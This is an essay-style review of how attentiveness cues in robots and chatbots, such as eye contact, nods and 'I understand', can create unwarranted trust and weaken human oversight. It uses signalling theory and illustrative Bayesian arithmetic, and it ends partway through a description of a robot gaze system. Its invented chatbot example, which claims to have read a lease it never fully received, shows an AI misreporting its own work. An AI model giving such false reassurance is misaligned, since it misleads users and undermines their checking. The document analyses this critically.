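# Attentiveness cues in social machines and unwarranted trust

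## Attentiveness cues, trust and oversight

Attentiveness cues are behaviours that people read as signs of attention, such as eye contact, a nod or a well-timed "I see". Engineers now build them into robots, voice assistants and chatbots. These cues are usually decent evidence of attention when they come from a person, but a machine can produce them whether or not it is processing anything relevant. People may therefore trust the machine more than its performance warrants and check it less than they should.

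Suppose a worker shares an assembly bench with a robot that has one arm and a head with eyes displayed on a screen. When she steps up to the bench, a simple face detector turns the head and points the eyes at her face. The camera that guides the arm hangs over a parts bin on the far side, and its software is selecting a bracket to grip. Nothing in the arm's controller represents the worker. She sees the eyes, assumes the robot knows she is there, and reaches across its path for a screwdriver without watching the arm.

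The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) describes a robot that refers to objects by moving a physical head and a pair of on-screen eyes, which cannot see. The robot in *Eye, Robot* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does have cameras inside its eyes, but even there one model picks the target and another generates the lifelike movement towards it.

The worker's inference would have been reasonable with a human colleague. Wohltjen and Wheatley explain in *Interpersonal eye-tracking reveals the dynamics of interacting minds* (2024) that human gaze has a dual function: people point their eyes at things to see them, which lets others tell what they are looking at. (Signalling theorists call a sign with this kind of physical link to what it shows an index.) The link is loose, since anyone can look at a speaker while thinking about something else. In a robot there may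 be no link at all. A machine attends to something, in the sense that matters at the bench, when its sensors detect it and the result can change what the machine does next. By that standard, the robot's head attends to the worker's face, but its arm does not attend to her hand.

### What the cues tell people

In *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, Admoni and Scassellati (2017) count as social gaze any gaze that an observer can interpret as communicative, whatever the designer intended. A robot that turns its head only to give its camera a better view is producing social gaze if a person might notice. Whether other behaviours are attentiveness cues also depends on how people interpret them.

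Mutual gaze, or eye contact, occurs when two parties look at each other's eyes or face, so a robot that points its eyes at a worker's turned back is not engaged in it. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* (Caruana, Hechler and colleagues, 2025) describes eye contact between people as a special signal that someone is ready, or intends, to communicate. *I Can See It in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) notes that looking away can cut off the contact or show dislike, and that people look longer at those whose appearance surprises them. A long look therefore has more than one possible cause, even among humans.

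Gaze following means looking where the partner has just looked. If the worker glances at a loose screw and a colleague then looks at it too, she learns that the colleague noticed her glance and probably the screw. The two now have joint attention, a shared focus on one object. Admoni and Scassellati describe how joint attention can run in phases, from eye contact to the object and back to eye contact, where the last look makes sure that both share the experience.

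Nods are less specific because they can show continued attention, understanding or agreement, and listeners seem to vary the form to suit. According to Holler's review, *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* (2022), nods that begin with an upward movement are more closely linked to understanding than other nods.

Leaning in is even more ambiguous. *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors* treats a listener's forward lean as a salient display of attention, interest and agreement. But Holler notes that people also lean forward when they have not understood the speaker and want clarification, and they may hold the lean until they get it. Among people seated at computers, a forward lean with the head resting on the hands usually goes with boredom or difficulty, according to *Non-Instrumental Movement Inhibition (NIMI)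 Differentially Suppresses Head and Thigh Movements*.

Approach and following are whole-body cues. A person who turns towards someone and comes closer shows a wish to start or continue an interaction, and one who then walks along shows continuing interest. People read more than attention into these cues. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which people took a robot's following, staying close and responding as signs of warmth, care and willingness to help. But a robot that follows someone may only be keeping a fixed distance from a moving shape.

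Other cues are heard or read. Short listening sounds such as "uh huh" and "mhm", which linguists call backchannels, let a speaker carry on. Clark and Brennan (1991) explain in *Grounding in Communication* that these sounds count as evidence of understanding because a listener who makes one passes up a chance to ask the speaker to repeat or clarify something, which implies that she thinks she has understood so far. Verbal acknowledgements range from "I see" to a paraphrase of what the speaker said, and the longer ones are usually more informative. Holler suggests that a response fitted to the content, such as a wince at a painful story, may show understanding less ambiguously than a generic nod or "mhm". A chatbot that opens every reply with "I understand" is giving a generic response.

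All these cues belong to a larger business that Clark and Brennan call grounding, by which two people reach the shared belief that one has understood the other well enough for the purpose at hand. They distinguish four states in which a listener may be after a speaker has said something:

- The listener did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- The listener noticed, but did not hear it correctly.
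- The listener heard it correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- The listener understood.

Eye contact is good evidence that a listener has noticed the speaker, but rather poor evidence that the listener has understood. Speakers still treat unbroken attention as basic evidence that they are being understood, because in ordinary conversation it usually is, and because a listener who gets lost tends to look puzzled or ask. A machine that can't look puzzled removes that safeguard, since its gaze stays steady whenever it misunderstands.

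### Trust, overtrust, compliance and oversight

The usual definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Lee and See also discuss a rival definition, in which trust is a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. They prefer to define trust as an attitude because this separates it from behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore leave a trusted machine switched off because setting it up takes too long, or use a distrusted one because there is no time to do the job by hand.

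Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Lee and See show this on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. A review co-written by Jonker and Tielman found no single definition of "appropriate trust" in AI, but any definition of too much trust has to compare the trust with something about the machine.

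A high trust rating alone therefore cannot show overtrust. Workers might rate the bench robot at 4 out of 7 with its eyes switched off and 5.5 with them on. With these same ratings, the eyes would have reduced undertrust if the arm almost always stops for a human hand, but increased overtrust if it often fails to stop. There is also no way to convert failures per thousand movements into points on a questionnaire, so knowing the failure rate helps most when people also have to make a decision that depends on it, such as whether to accept a piece of advice that happens to be wrong.

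Even when trust matches a machine's capability on average, it can lack what Lee and See call specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes one part of a system from another, and high temporal specificity when it rises and falls with the machine's capability from moment to moment. The worker's trust has neither, because she credits the arm with something she saw the head do, and if the arm's camera did sometimes cover her side of the bench, she could not tell when from the fixed gaze.

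Compliance is doing what the machine recommends or asks. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, add that the person must have been free to refuse, and must have noticed and understood the request. Experimenters like compliance as a measure of trust because they can observe it directly. In the formal version, which comes from research on warning systems, people comply when

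P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S)

Here A is the required action, N means that the action is necessary, and S means that the warning system is in use. The formula holds when people take a necessary action more often with the system than without it. It includes a useful baseline, but covers only the cases where following the machine is right. Compliance suggests overtrust in the other cases, where the machine recommends something unnecessary or harmful. Even then, people may comply out of politeness or because little is at stake.

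The worker at the bench relied on the robot but did not comply with it, since it made no requests. Lee and See use "reliance" broadly, for behaviour that depends on the automation, while research on warnings uses it more narrowly, for taking no action when no warning comes. The worker's behaviour fits both definitions. An experiment showing that people follow a friendly robot's advice does not directly show that they would stop watching its arm.

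Oversight, the activity she dropped, means watching a machine's work, checking it and stepping in when it is wrong. Trust and oversight are partial substitutes. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical. That is often sensible, because nobody can check everything and checks on a reliable machine mostly waste time, but it goes badly when the machine is failing. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Overtrust can therefore occur without attentiveness cues such as eyes or nods, so any claim against these cues has to be that they add to the problem.

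### From the cue to the unchecked machine

The worry about attentiveness cues amounts to a chain of four steps:

1. A person sees or hears the cue.
2. The person infers that the machine is attending to her, or to what she is doing or saying.
3. She infers that it is therefore competent, or well disposed towards her.
4. She checks it less.

The two halves of step 3 correspond to two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust, as Manor and colleagues define it, is the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its tasks accurately. Affective trust is emotional closeness, the sense that the robot is supportive and cares. A person can have one without the other, for example if she finds a clumsy robot endearing. Researchers traditionally attributed cognitive trust to a robot's performance and affective trust to things like its attentiveness. On that view, nodding would make people feel closer to a robot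 but wouldn't make them think it was more reliable.

There are reasons to doubt that the two are so separate. Manor and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to be practical machines without social abilities, so an attentive robot exceeds expectations and seems more able in general. Affective trust may also be harder to lose. Lee and See report that trust between people is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of someone's motives than when it rests on reliability alone. If this also holds for machines, a worker who feels that the robot looks out for her may keep trusting it after it drops a few brackets, although its apparent concern is no evidence of how fast the arm can brake.

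Trust can go wrong at two points in the chain. The first is step 2, where a person infers that the machine is attending. In the bench example, the arm's software has no information about the worker, so she is wrong about what the machine is processing. The second is step 3, where a person infers that the machine is competent. If the camera were moved to track the worker's hand, and the eyes turned to her only while it did so, she would be right that the robot was attending. But the arm would still hit her if the software misjudged where her hand would be in half a second.

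Text systems can fail at the same two points. A chatbot might tell a tenant that it has read her lease carefully, then give her a wrong answer about the break clause. The upload may have failed after the second page, so that the clause never reached the model, or the model may have processed the whole lease and misread the clause. The tenant sees the same reassurance and the same wrong answer in both cases, but the two failures need different fixes. Showing the cue only when the whole lease has been processed would address the failed upload but not the misreading.

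A cue can also be false while the trust is harmless. Suppose the arm has a light curtain, a safety device that halts it whenever something breaks a beam across its path. The eyes on the screen still see nothing and the worker is still wrong about them, but she now has good reason to be confident that the arm will stop. Whether a cue misleads people about a machine's attention is therefore a separate question from whether it leads to overtrust, and evidence for one does not settle the other.

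The chain can also break at any step. People may not notice the eyes, or may regard them as decoration. They may believe the robot has seen them and still keep watching its arm, as a careful driver keeps watching a cyclist who has just made eye contact. Step 4 also has a rival explanation. A moving face draws the gaze, and a worker who is looking at the robot's eyes is not looking at its arm, however competent she thinks it is. Her oversight would then fall without any change in trust, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the decline.

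## Signalling theory and when a cue of attention is informative

The worker at the bench reads the robot's eyes as she would read a colleague's. How much she can conclude from eye contact depends on how often the robot's eyes meet hers when the arm's software is tracking her hand, compared with when it has no data on her. Signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed separately in the 1970s, deals with the more general problem of why anyone should believe a signal when the sender might gain by faking it.

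### What keeps a signal honest

Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, takes her definition of a cue from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A cue is any feature of the world that helps a person or animal decide what to do next. The carbon dioxide in someone's breath is a cue to a hungry mosquito, although nobody breathes out to attract mosquitoes. A signal is a cue that evolved, or was intended, to inform a receiver. Eye contact and nods are cues, and when a designer adds them to a robot for people to notice, they are also signals. A signal that receivers ignore brings the sender no benefit and tends to die out, whereas people exhale carbon dioxide whether or not mosquitoes are present.

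Mimicry means displaying a trusted sign without having the quality it normally shows. Some edible butterflies have the bright warning colours of a poisonous species, so birds leave them alone. As Donath explains, this works only while the mimics are fairly rare, because a bird that bites a bright butterfly then usually gets a poisonous one. If mimics become common, the bird usually gets a good meal, and the colours stop protecting either kind of butterfly.

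Something therefore has to limit the faking, and Donath's answer is cost. A signal stays reliable when two conditions hold:

honest sender: gain from being believed > cost of signalling

false sender: gain from being believed < cost of signalling

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a reliable signal wastes some of what it advertises. He called this the handicap principle. For example, a gazelle that sees a predator may jump on the spot before it runs. Only a fit gazelle can spare the time and energy, so the predator does better to chase another. Many biologists resisted the idea, partly because Zahavi was vague about the mechanism, until Alan Grafen used a formal game in 1990 to show that costly honest signalling can be stable, meaning that no player does better by switching strategy.

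The same signal can also be worth more to one sender than to another. *An android architecture for bio-inspired honest signalling in Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Sorbello, Tramonte and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of nestlings whose loud cries may attract predators. A starving chick will take that risk for a meal, but a well-fed chick has too little to gain.

An index is reliable without any waste, because the sender cannot produce it without having the quality. A tiger marks its territory by scratching trees, and a small tiger cannot reach as high as a big one. Maynard Smith and Harper joked that this would fail if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. People often find ways to produce an index without having the quality. According to *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft, a winter tan was decent evidence that someone could afford a holiday in the sun until tanning parlours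 opened.

Conventional signals, such as a wedding ring or the sentence "I like your hat", mean what they do only by agreement. The nearest term in economics is cheap talk, meaning messages that use up none of the sender's resources and commit the sender to nothing. Conventional signals can still be reliable if few people want to fake them, as with a bumper sticker for a political candidate, or if the community punishes fakers, as it does drivers who fit a police siren to get through traffic. A chatbot's "I understand" is close to cheap talk, because the program can print it after any message.

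A well-known objection to the handicap principle is that honest signals need not be costly, even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed this in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001) by constructing equilibria for Grafen's own game in which honest senders bear no cost. Senders stay honest in these equilibria because they would lose by deviating, and since nobody deviates, an observer sees only cost-free signals. Much of human speech seems to work this way. Lying takes no more effort than telling the truth, but a liar may suffer for it later. The condition on the false sender therefore still holds, but an honest sender doesn't have to waste anything.

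For a robot, the gains and losses that count are the manufacturer's. To make the bench robot's eye contact honest, the manufacturer would need a camera that covers the worker's side, software that tracks her hand, and a link from that software to both the arm and the eyes. The false version needs only a face detector and a screen. Honest eye contact therefore costs more than false eye contact, the reverse of what the handicap principle requires, and once the eyes are installed, each glance is practically free. The argument of Lachmann and colleagues implies that the glances could stay free and still be honest, but only if the manufacturer stood to lose something by selling the false version.

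### Human gaze as an index

One reason to treat human gaze as an index is that people see fine detail only with the fovea, a small pit in the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. To read a label or judge exactly where someone's fingers are, a sighted person has to turn her eyes until the image falls on the fovea, so she can't inspect one thing closely while her eyes point at another. The iris and the fovea turn together, so an onlooker who can see where the iris points also knows roughly where her vision is sharp.

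Gaze is close to an index of where someone can see sharply, but it is weaker evidence of attention, since the person may be thinking about something else. People can also notice a moving hand in the corner of the eye, so a colleague who is looking away may still have seen it. Even the link between gaze and sight has an exception in humans, because a glass eye may turn with the living eye but cannot see.

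Most robot eyes resemble the glass eye. Painted eyes never move. Eyes on a screen are drawings, and the camera may be in the chest, on the ceiling or, as at the bench, over a parts bin. Motorised eyes point wherever a program turns them, and a controller trained on recordings of people can copy the timing of human glances without their function. Even a camera behind the pupil does not make gaze a reliable sign of attention. A wide-angle camera has no fovea and covers most of a room at once, so the robot may be tracking a worker while its eyes point elsewhere, or it may have her in view while its software uses none of the pixels that show her.

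An engineer could restore the link between gaze and sight by giving the robot a camera with a narrow field of view in each eye and no other source of images. The robot would then have to aim its eyes to see, much as people do. Its gaze would be an index of what the cameras receive, but it wouldn't show what the software does with the images.

### Did human eyes evolve to be read?

Human eyes show a good deal of white sclera, the tissue around the iris. The cooperative eye hypothesis holds that this whiteness evolved because early humans whose gaze was easy to follow cooperated better with one another. If so, human gaze is a signal in the strict sense, meaning that it evolved because it informed others. Otherwise, if gaze is nearly an index in people, that may be only a by-product of how eyes work.

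Tomasello, Hare and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Reliance on head versus eyes in the gaze following of great apes and human infants* (2007). An experimenter looked up at the ceiling with only his eyes, only his head (eyes shut), both, or neither. Great apes followed mainly the head, though the eyes had some effect. Human infants relied almost entirely on the eyes. These results support the view that people are specially tuned to eyes, but provide little evidence about why the sclera is white.

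Later measurements of eye colour have weakened the evolutionary account. Perea-García and colleagues reported in *Scleral pigmentation leads to conspicuous, not cryptic, eye morphology in chimpanzees* (2019) that iris and sclera contrast about as strongly in chimpanzees and bonobos as in humans, though in chimpanzees the sclera is the darker of the two. Caspar and colleagues compared fifteen ape species, including humans, in *Ocular pigmentation in humans, great apes, and gibbons is not suggestive of communicative functions* (2021). They disagreed that chimpanzees' eyes are conspicuous, but they found that colouring varied along a continuum across the species and did not match how much each one communicates by gaze. They suggested that genetic drift and sexual selection might explain the differences.

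Newer evidence, however, suggests that a white sclera does make gaze easier to read. Kano and colleagues (2022) had humans and chimpanzees judge the direction of gaze in photographs. Both species did better with human eyes than with chimpanzee eyes, especially when the images were small or dark, and both did better with chimpanzee eyes when the experimenters reversed the light and dark parts. These results do not establish that the white sclera evolved for that purpose.

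The argument about robots doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Even if the white of the eye were an accident, the optical link would hold, and people would still learn from daily experience that a colleague's gaze is worth following. If the hypothesis is right, it mostly adds a reason to expect the habit of following gaze to be hard to switch off.

### People feign attention too

One objection is that people also fake cues of attention. Students nod through lectures they are not following, and guests keep looking at a host whose story they have stopped listening to. Donath points out that people tolerate a fair amount of dishonesty in a signal when believing it does them little harm, as with the compliment "you look great", and polite listening is similar.

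A person who feigns attention makes sacrifices and takes risks that a robot does not. A guest who looks at his host can't also read his phone, because the foveas of both eyes point the same way. Having given up the alternatives, he has little reason not to listen. If he doesn't listen, he risks the embarrassment of being asked a question he can't answer. A robot can hold a worker's gaze and sort brackets at the same time, with no loss of performance at either.

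The objection does show that human eye contact is an imperfect cue of attention, and that some people are much better at feigning than others. Technology can also make the cue less reliable. Some video-call software redraws a speaker's eyes so that they seem to look into the camera while the speaker is reading something else on the screen. The comparison with robots depends on how much more often people make eye contact when they are attending than when they are not. Feigning and daydreaming reduce that difference, but a worker who allows for them can still learn something from a colleague's gaze.

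### What eye contact is worth in numbers

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Before she looks up, the worker thinks it equally likely that her partner is attending to her hand or not, so her prior belief is 0.5. A human partner makes eye contact with probability 0.8 when attending and 0.2 when not, the second figure being the feigners and daydreamers. If a human partner meets her eyes, Bayes' rule gives

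P(attending | eye contact) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The robot tracks faces. It makes eye contact with probability 0.9 when the arm's software is attending to her hand, and also with probability 0.9 when it is not. The same rule gives

P(attending | eye contact) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

The robot makes eye contact more often than the person does, but its eye contact is not evidence that it is paying attention. Seeing it when she looks up should therefore not change her belief about whether the robot is attending to her.

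Now suppose that a check, such as pausing to watch the arm, always prevents the harm but takes time and effort equal to a loss of 1. If she doesn't check and the partner is not attending, she loses 4. With the correct belief of 0.5 that the robot is attending, going ahead unchecked has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than 1, so she should check. If she applies the human figures to the robot, her belief is 0.8 and the expected loss appears to be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she does not check. Her arithmetic is correct, but because she used the wrong likelihoods, she takes an expected loss of 2 each time instead of the loss of 1 from checking.

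The mistake does no harm when the robot looks away, because she uses the human figures to put the chance of attention at 0.2 and checks, which is the right decision. But this robot looks away only a tenth of the time, so she skips nine checks in ten.

She should stop checking once her belief that the robot is attending exceeds 0.75, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. If her prior is 0.5, eye contact can raise her belief above that threshold only if the robot makes it more than three times as often when attending as when not. For example, a robot that meets her eyes 90% of the time when attending would have to do so less than 30% of the time when it isn't. A contingent cue, one that appears only when the processing it suggests is taking place, would easily meet this requirement.

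Her prior matters as well. If long experience with the arm had put it at 0.9, she would be right to skip the check whatever the eyes did. If it were 0.2, applying the human figures would raise it only to 0.5, and she would still check. With these costs, applying them changes her decision only when her prior is between about 0.43 and 0.75. An uninformative cue therefore does the most harm with machines that people are unsure about, which presumably includes most new ones.

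### Trust as the detection of a type

The example treats the robot's attention as a hidden fact that the worker infers from a visible sign. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a similar account of trust between people in *Trust in Signs* (2001). They start from a game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second. *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (Beckert, 2005) gives a version with simple payoffs. If the first player refuses, both get 0. If she trusts the second player and he honours that trust, both get 1. If he abuses it, she loses 1 and he gets 2.

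On these payoffs he should always abuse it. She has reason to trust only if she thinks he may be a type of person who won't, for instance because he is honest or cares about her. With a gain of 1 against a loss of 1, she needs to think this more likely than not. Bacharach and Gambetta call such hidden qualities krypta, and the signs that she can see manifesta. Her problem then has two parts, because she wants to know whether he is trustworthy and has to work it out from signs that an untrustworthy person would also like to display. A sign is secure against mimicry, in their account, only if it is cheap enough for people with the quality and too expensive for opportunists. (Gambetta later studied how taxi drivers in New York and Belfast solve this problem with strangers who want a ride.)

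Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, express the cost condition as a range. Their model has long-term types, who expect many dealings with the same partner, and short-term types, who don't. Suppose, using Beckert's payoffs again, that a long-term type values the whole relationship at 5. A gift that costs him 3 is then worth giving if it wins his partner's trust. A short-term type can gain only 2, by abusing that trust once, so the same gift would leave him worse off. Any gift that costs between 2 and 5 therefore distinguishes the two types.

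Laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland supported most of the model's predictions, but not the main one, that the chance to send a costly signal would raise trust. It did not raise trust overall, and under certain conditions it reduced it. Przepiorka and Diekmann attribute this to the many short-term types who honoured trust anyway. A costly signal may not be worth having when most partners are already trustworthy.

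Beckert doubts that signs separate trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones as reliably as signalling theory requires. Markets produce more signs than buyers can interpret, and sellers know which ones win trust. A dishonest seller may even spend more on looking honest than an honest one does, in which case the signs no longer distinguish them. Beckert concludes that much trust comes from a convincing performance and acts as a "tranquilizer" that lets people go ahead despite the remaining uncertainty. A robot's steady gaze might have the same effect on someone working next to its moving arm.

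Signalling theory needs one change to fit the example of the robot at the bench. The robot has no payoffs, so the other player is its manufacturer, which benefits if the robot seems attentive, whether or not it is. The hidden quality is whether data about the person's hand reach the arm's controller.

### How much faking survives

Receivers are not helpless, since they can investigate. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models what happens when they do, with cases such as teenagers who buy alcohol with fake identity cards. Some of those who display a sign have the quality and some are mimics. The receiver can pay a cost *d* to investigate. A mimic who gets through costs the receiver a loss *l*, and a mimic under investigation still gets through with probability *p*. Investigation is worthwhile when the share of mimics among those who display the sign exceeds

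β* = d / [l(1 − p)]

With the worker's figures, where *d* is 1, *l* is 4 and a check never fails, this threshold is 0.25. She should check if more than a quarter of the eye contact she meets occurs without attention, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold.

Fearon's game has three outcomes. In the first, all the would-be mimics make up less than a quarter of the displays, so nobody investigates and every mimic succeeds. In the second, they would make up more than a quarter, so receivers investigate some of the time and the share of mimics settles at a quarter. Receivers would investigate more if the share rose above that, which would deter some mimics, and would stop investigating if it fell below. In the third, mimicry is worthwhile even when investigation is certain. Receivers then investigate every display, and the share of mimics stays above a quarter.

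In the middle outcome, the share of displays that are false depends on what the receiver loses by checking or by missing a mimic, not on how much mimics gain. If the receiver lost 40 instead of 4 by missing a mimic, only 2.5% of displays would be false. If checks caught only half of the mimics, the figure would rise from 25% to 50%. So faking should be rare where errors are serious and easy to detect, and common where checking is laborious or unreliable. A claim to have read a long lease carefully falls in the second group, because the tenant can check it properly only by reading the lease herself.

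It is doubtful that machines reach this equilibrium. In the model, the risk of getting caught deters mimics. But the manufacturer loses nothing when a worker checks the arm and finds that it was not tracking her, unless she complains or buys another brand next time. Her employer can exert more pressure because it can test a robot before buying it. Fearon shows that in the middle outcome a receiver does better by committing in advance to investigate everyone, as a shop does by posting a sign that it checks every customer's age. The commitment deters mimics who would have risked an occasional check.

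### Whether users find out

Fearon's equilibrium also assumes that receivers know roughly how good they are at spotting mimics. He doubts this, because a successful mimic usually leaves no trace. People who overestimate their ability to detect mimics will investigate too little, and their later experience may not correct the mistake.

Unlike a bird that eats an edible mimic, the worker usually does not find out at once that the cue was false. Suppose the cost of 4 in the example is an average, based on one injury with a cost of 4,000 in every thousand unattended reaches. If she reaches across the arm forty times a day and the robot is not tracking her for half of them, she can expect an average of fifty working days between injuries. On the other days, the eyes are on her when she reaches and she is not hurt. Each uneventful reach seems to confirm that the robot had noticed her, even when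 it had not and the arm was just somewhere else.

She would learn more by checking than by waiting for an accident, but the cue discourages checking. The error can then sustain itself, because the more she relies on the eyes, the less she sees of what the arm does when they are on her. When something does go wrong, she may not connect it with the gaze and might instead blame a faulty gripper or her own haste.

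Her colleagues' eye contact is still good evidence that they are paying attention, and they greatly outnumber the robots. Unlike the bird, which can't tell the butterflies from their mimics, she can easily tell people from robots, so she could have different expectations for each. Experimenters can test whether she does by deliberately making a robot's gaze unreliable.

People should get better feedback on a cue when errors are frequent, visible and easy to trace to it. If a voice assistant lights up as if listening and then sets the wrong timer, its owner finds out within minutes. But someone whose chatbot claims to have read her lease may not learn whether it did until she tries to move out. So people may learn to discount the cues that do them little harm while still believing the ones that could do serious harm.

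### How roboticists use the terms

Roboticists have borrowed this vocabulary, not always with its original meaning, and "honest signals" is the most confusing case. Alex Pentland, a computer scientist, uses the phrase for unconscious behaviour in conversation that reveals interest, influence or engagement, and that wearable sensors can record. As Sorbello and colleagues summarise it, one of Pentland's four types is "mimicry", meaning that people nod, lean and otherwise adjust to each other, whereas to a biologist mimicry is the imitation that honest signals have to withstand.

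Pentland's signals are supposed to be honest because people produce them without thinking and can't easily control them. In biology, what matters is whether faking a signal would harm the signaller more than it helps, and plenty of involuntary behaviour fails that test, such as a bored listener's habitual nod. Sorbello and colleagues designed a robot architecture to detect and display honest signals, and tried it on Geminoid HI-1, a remotely operated android that looks like its inventor, Hiroshi Ishiguro. Cameras tracked the joints of people who sat facing the android, and software sorted their movements into eleven gestures, such as approaching the robot or touching the head. These gestures may well reveal something about the people. But if a program made the android nod back, the nod would be neither unconscious nor hard to fake, so it wouldn't be honest in either sense.

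A second dispute is whether the distinction between signals and cues is useful for robots. Hegel, Gieselmann and colleagues (2011) think it is, in *Towards a Typology of Meaningful Signals and Cues in Social Robotics*. They reserve "signal" for what a roboticist explicitly builds in to influence the user, such as speech or a blinking light. Cues are the other features that inform an observer, whether the roboticist planned them, like an appealing face, or never considered them, like jerky movement. The distinction helps designers remember that a robot gives off information they did not intend.

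Hegel and colleagues regard every humanlike signal from a robot as deceptive because a robot is not a human being. They name gaze, breath and voice as typical examples, and warn that users who see through one such signal will probably find the robot's other signals less credible too. This view has some merit, but if every humanlike gaze counts as deceptive, the worker at the bench can't use that label to distinguish a robot whose eyes follow its working camera from one whose eyes follow nothing it uses, which is the distinction the worker needs.

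Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, reject the split. (Patrick Holthaus is also a co-author of the 2011 paper.) In animals, passive features such as warning colours evolved over generations, while an active display is something the animal does at the time. In a robot, the same people design the appearance and the behaviour at about the same time, so Holthaus and colleagues see little point in separating the two. They call everything a person perceives in a robot's actions a communicative signal, and describe it by five properties:

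- **Origin:** whether the signal imitates people or animals, is artificial, or is a mixture.
- **Deliberateness:** whether the designer intended it or it is a by-product of some other action.
- **Reference:** whether it concerns the robot's own state or something outside it.
- **Genuineness:** whether it is honest or deceptive.
- **Clarity:** whether its meaning is explicit or needs interpretation.

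They judge whether a signal is honest by the information the robot has, not by the facts. A receptionist robot that points a visitor the wrong way because of a faulty map is honest but mistaken. One of their examples is a robot that keeps its body, head and eyes turned towards a person. They classify this as an honest signal that it is attending to her, but add that it may become deceptive while the robot is temporarily unable to interact. Judging the same movement by the robot's state at the time suits machines much better than a general verdict on humanlike gaze.

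The scheme needs care with the bench robot because its eye contact can carry two messages. It is honest as a sign that the head has found the worker's face, but if it means that the arm is allowing for her hand, it is deceptive whenever the arm has no data on her. A designer therefore has to decide what message people take from the eye contact before judging its genuineness, and Holthaus and colleagues provide a worksheet with separate places for the message and for what the user perceives. Genuineness also has only two values, whereas the worker needs to know how much more often the signal appears when its message is true than when it is false.

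Holthaus and colleagues also suggest that the attentive robot could turn its eyes green when it detects a user. At the bench, green eyes controlled by the face detector would only repeat what the gaze already shows. If the arm's own tracking software controlled the colour, the worker could learn from it whether the arm had located her hand.

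## How machines come to produce cues of attention

People watching a robot cannot see which software controls its eyes, but research groups publish how their systems work, and the design often determines what a cue depends on. Designers mostly write rules for the cue, train a model to imitate recorded people, or reward a model according to how people respond to it.

### Scripted face tracking

The simplest script finds a face and points the eyes at it. *Enhancing the Sense of Attention from an Assistance Mobile Robot* (Rubies, Palacín and Clotet, 2022) describes a robot about as tall as a person, with a cartoon face on a flat screen and two cameras fixed above it. Software finds the faces in the camera images and moves the drawn pupils towards the nearest one. Geometry alone did not make the flat eyes convincing, so the team placed a mannequin head in front of the robot and adjusted the pupils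 by hand until the eye contact seemed strongest. They recorded 169 calibration points this way.

They then added movement to make the robot seem more attentive. The pupils jump between the person's eyes and mouth, as human eyes do when they study a face. The robot's cameras stay still, so the jumps don't help it see. The software places the mouth at a fixed point, 79% of the way down the square that the face detector draws, without detecting the mouth itself. The number of jumps varies at random from two to four, to avoid a predictable sequence. The eyes blink every 1.5 seconds.

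The direction of this gaze depends on whether something that looks like a face is present, but nothing the person does affects the blinks or the timing of the jumps. The paper's photographs show the robot making eye contact with the mannequin. Five members of the laboratory confirmed the sense of attention. Their reports are weak evidence of how the public would react, but the design is clear without them.

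A script can also control a robot's gaze independently of the conversation. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), NAO, a small humanoid robot, plays a word game with a person. A language model handles the robot's side of the discussion, while the experimental condition determines whether the head points mostly at the player's face or mostly at the board. In both conditions the robot avoids looking at the player for more than five seconds, because a longer stare is uncomfortable. The language model does not need the looks at the board to follow the game, since the experimenter enters each move by hand. A player who sees the robot look at the board may think it is considering the words, and it may well be, but its head would point there even if it were not.

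### Imitation of recorded people

Fixed rules reproduce little of the timing of human gaze, so some engineers learn the movement from people instead. Hu and colleagues did this at Columbia University for the robot in *Eye, Robot*, a soft-skinned face with 11 motorised joints in the neck, eyes and eyelids. Its gaze comes from four stages:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, receives a picture from the cameras in the eyes and a transcript of anything people have said. Its instructions are to choose the one object or person that deserves the most attention and return a box around it. For a person, the box must surround the face. If someone has spoken, the model also writes a reply.
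2. That model is too slow to steer the eyes, so a faster program outlines the target in each new image and keeps the eyes on its centre.
3. Another program turns the targets into a path for the eyes. It picks the time that they rest on each target at random, between 0.2 and 1 second, and can add brief glances in random directions.
4. A Transformer-VAE generates the full movement. This is a neural network that compresses the last second of motion into a short code, combines the code with the planned eye path, and outputs the next few frames for the neck, eyes and eyelids. It also estimates the probability of a blink. When that is high enough, the robot plays back one of 1,073 recorded human blinks, chosen at random.

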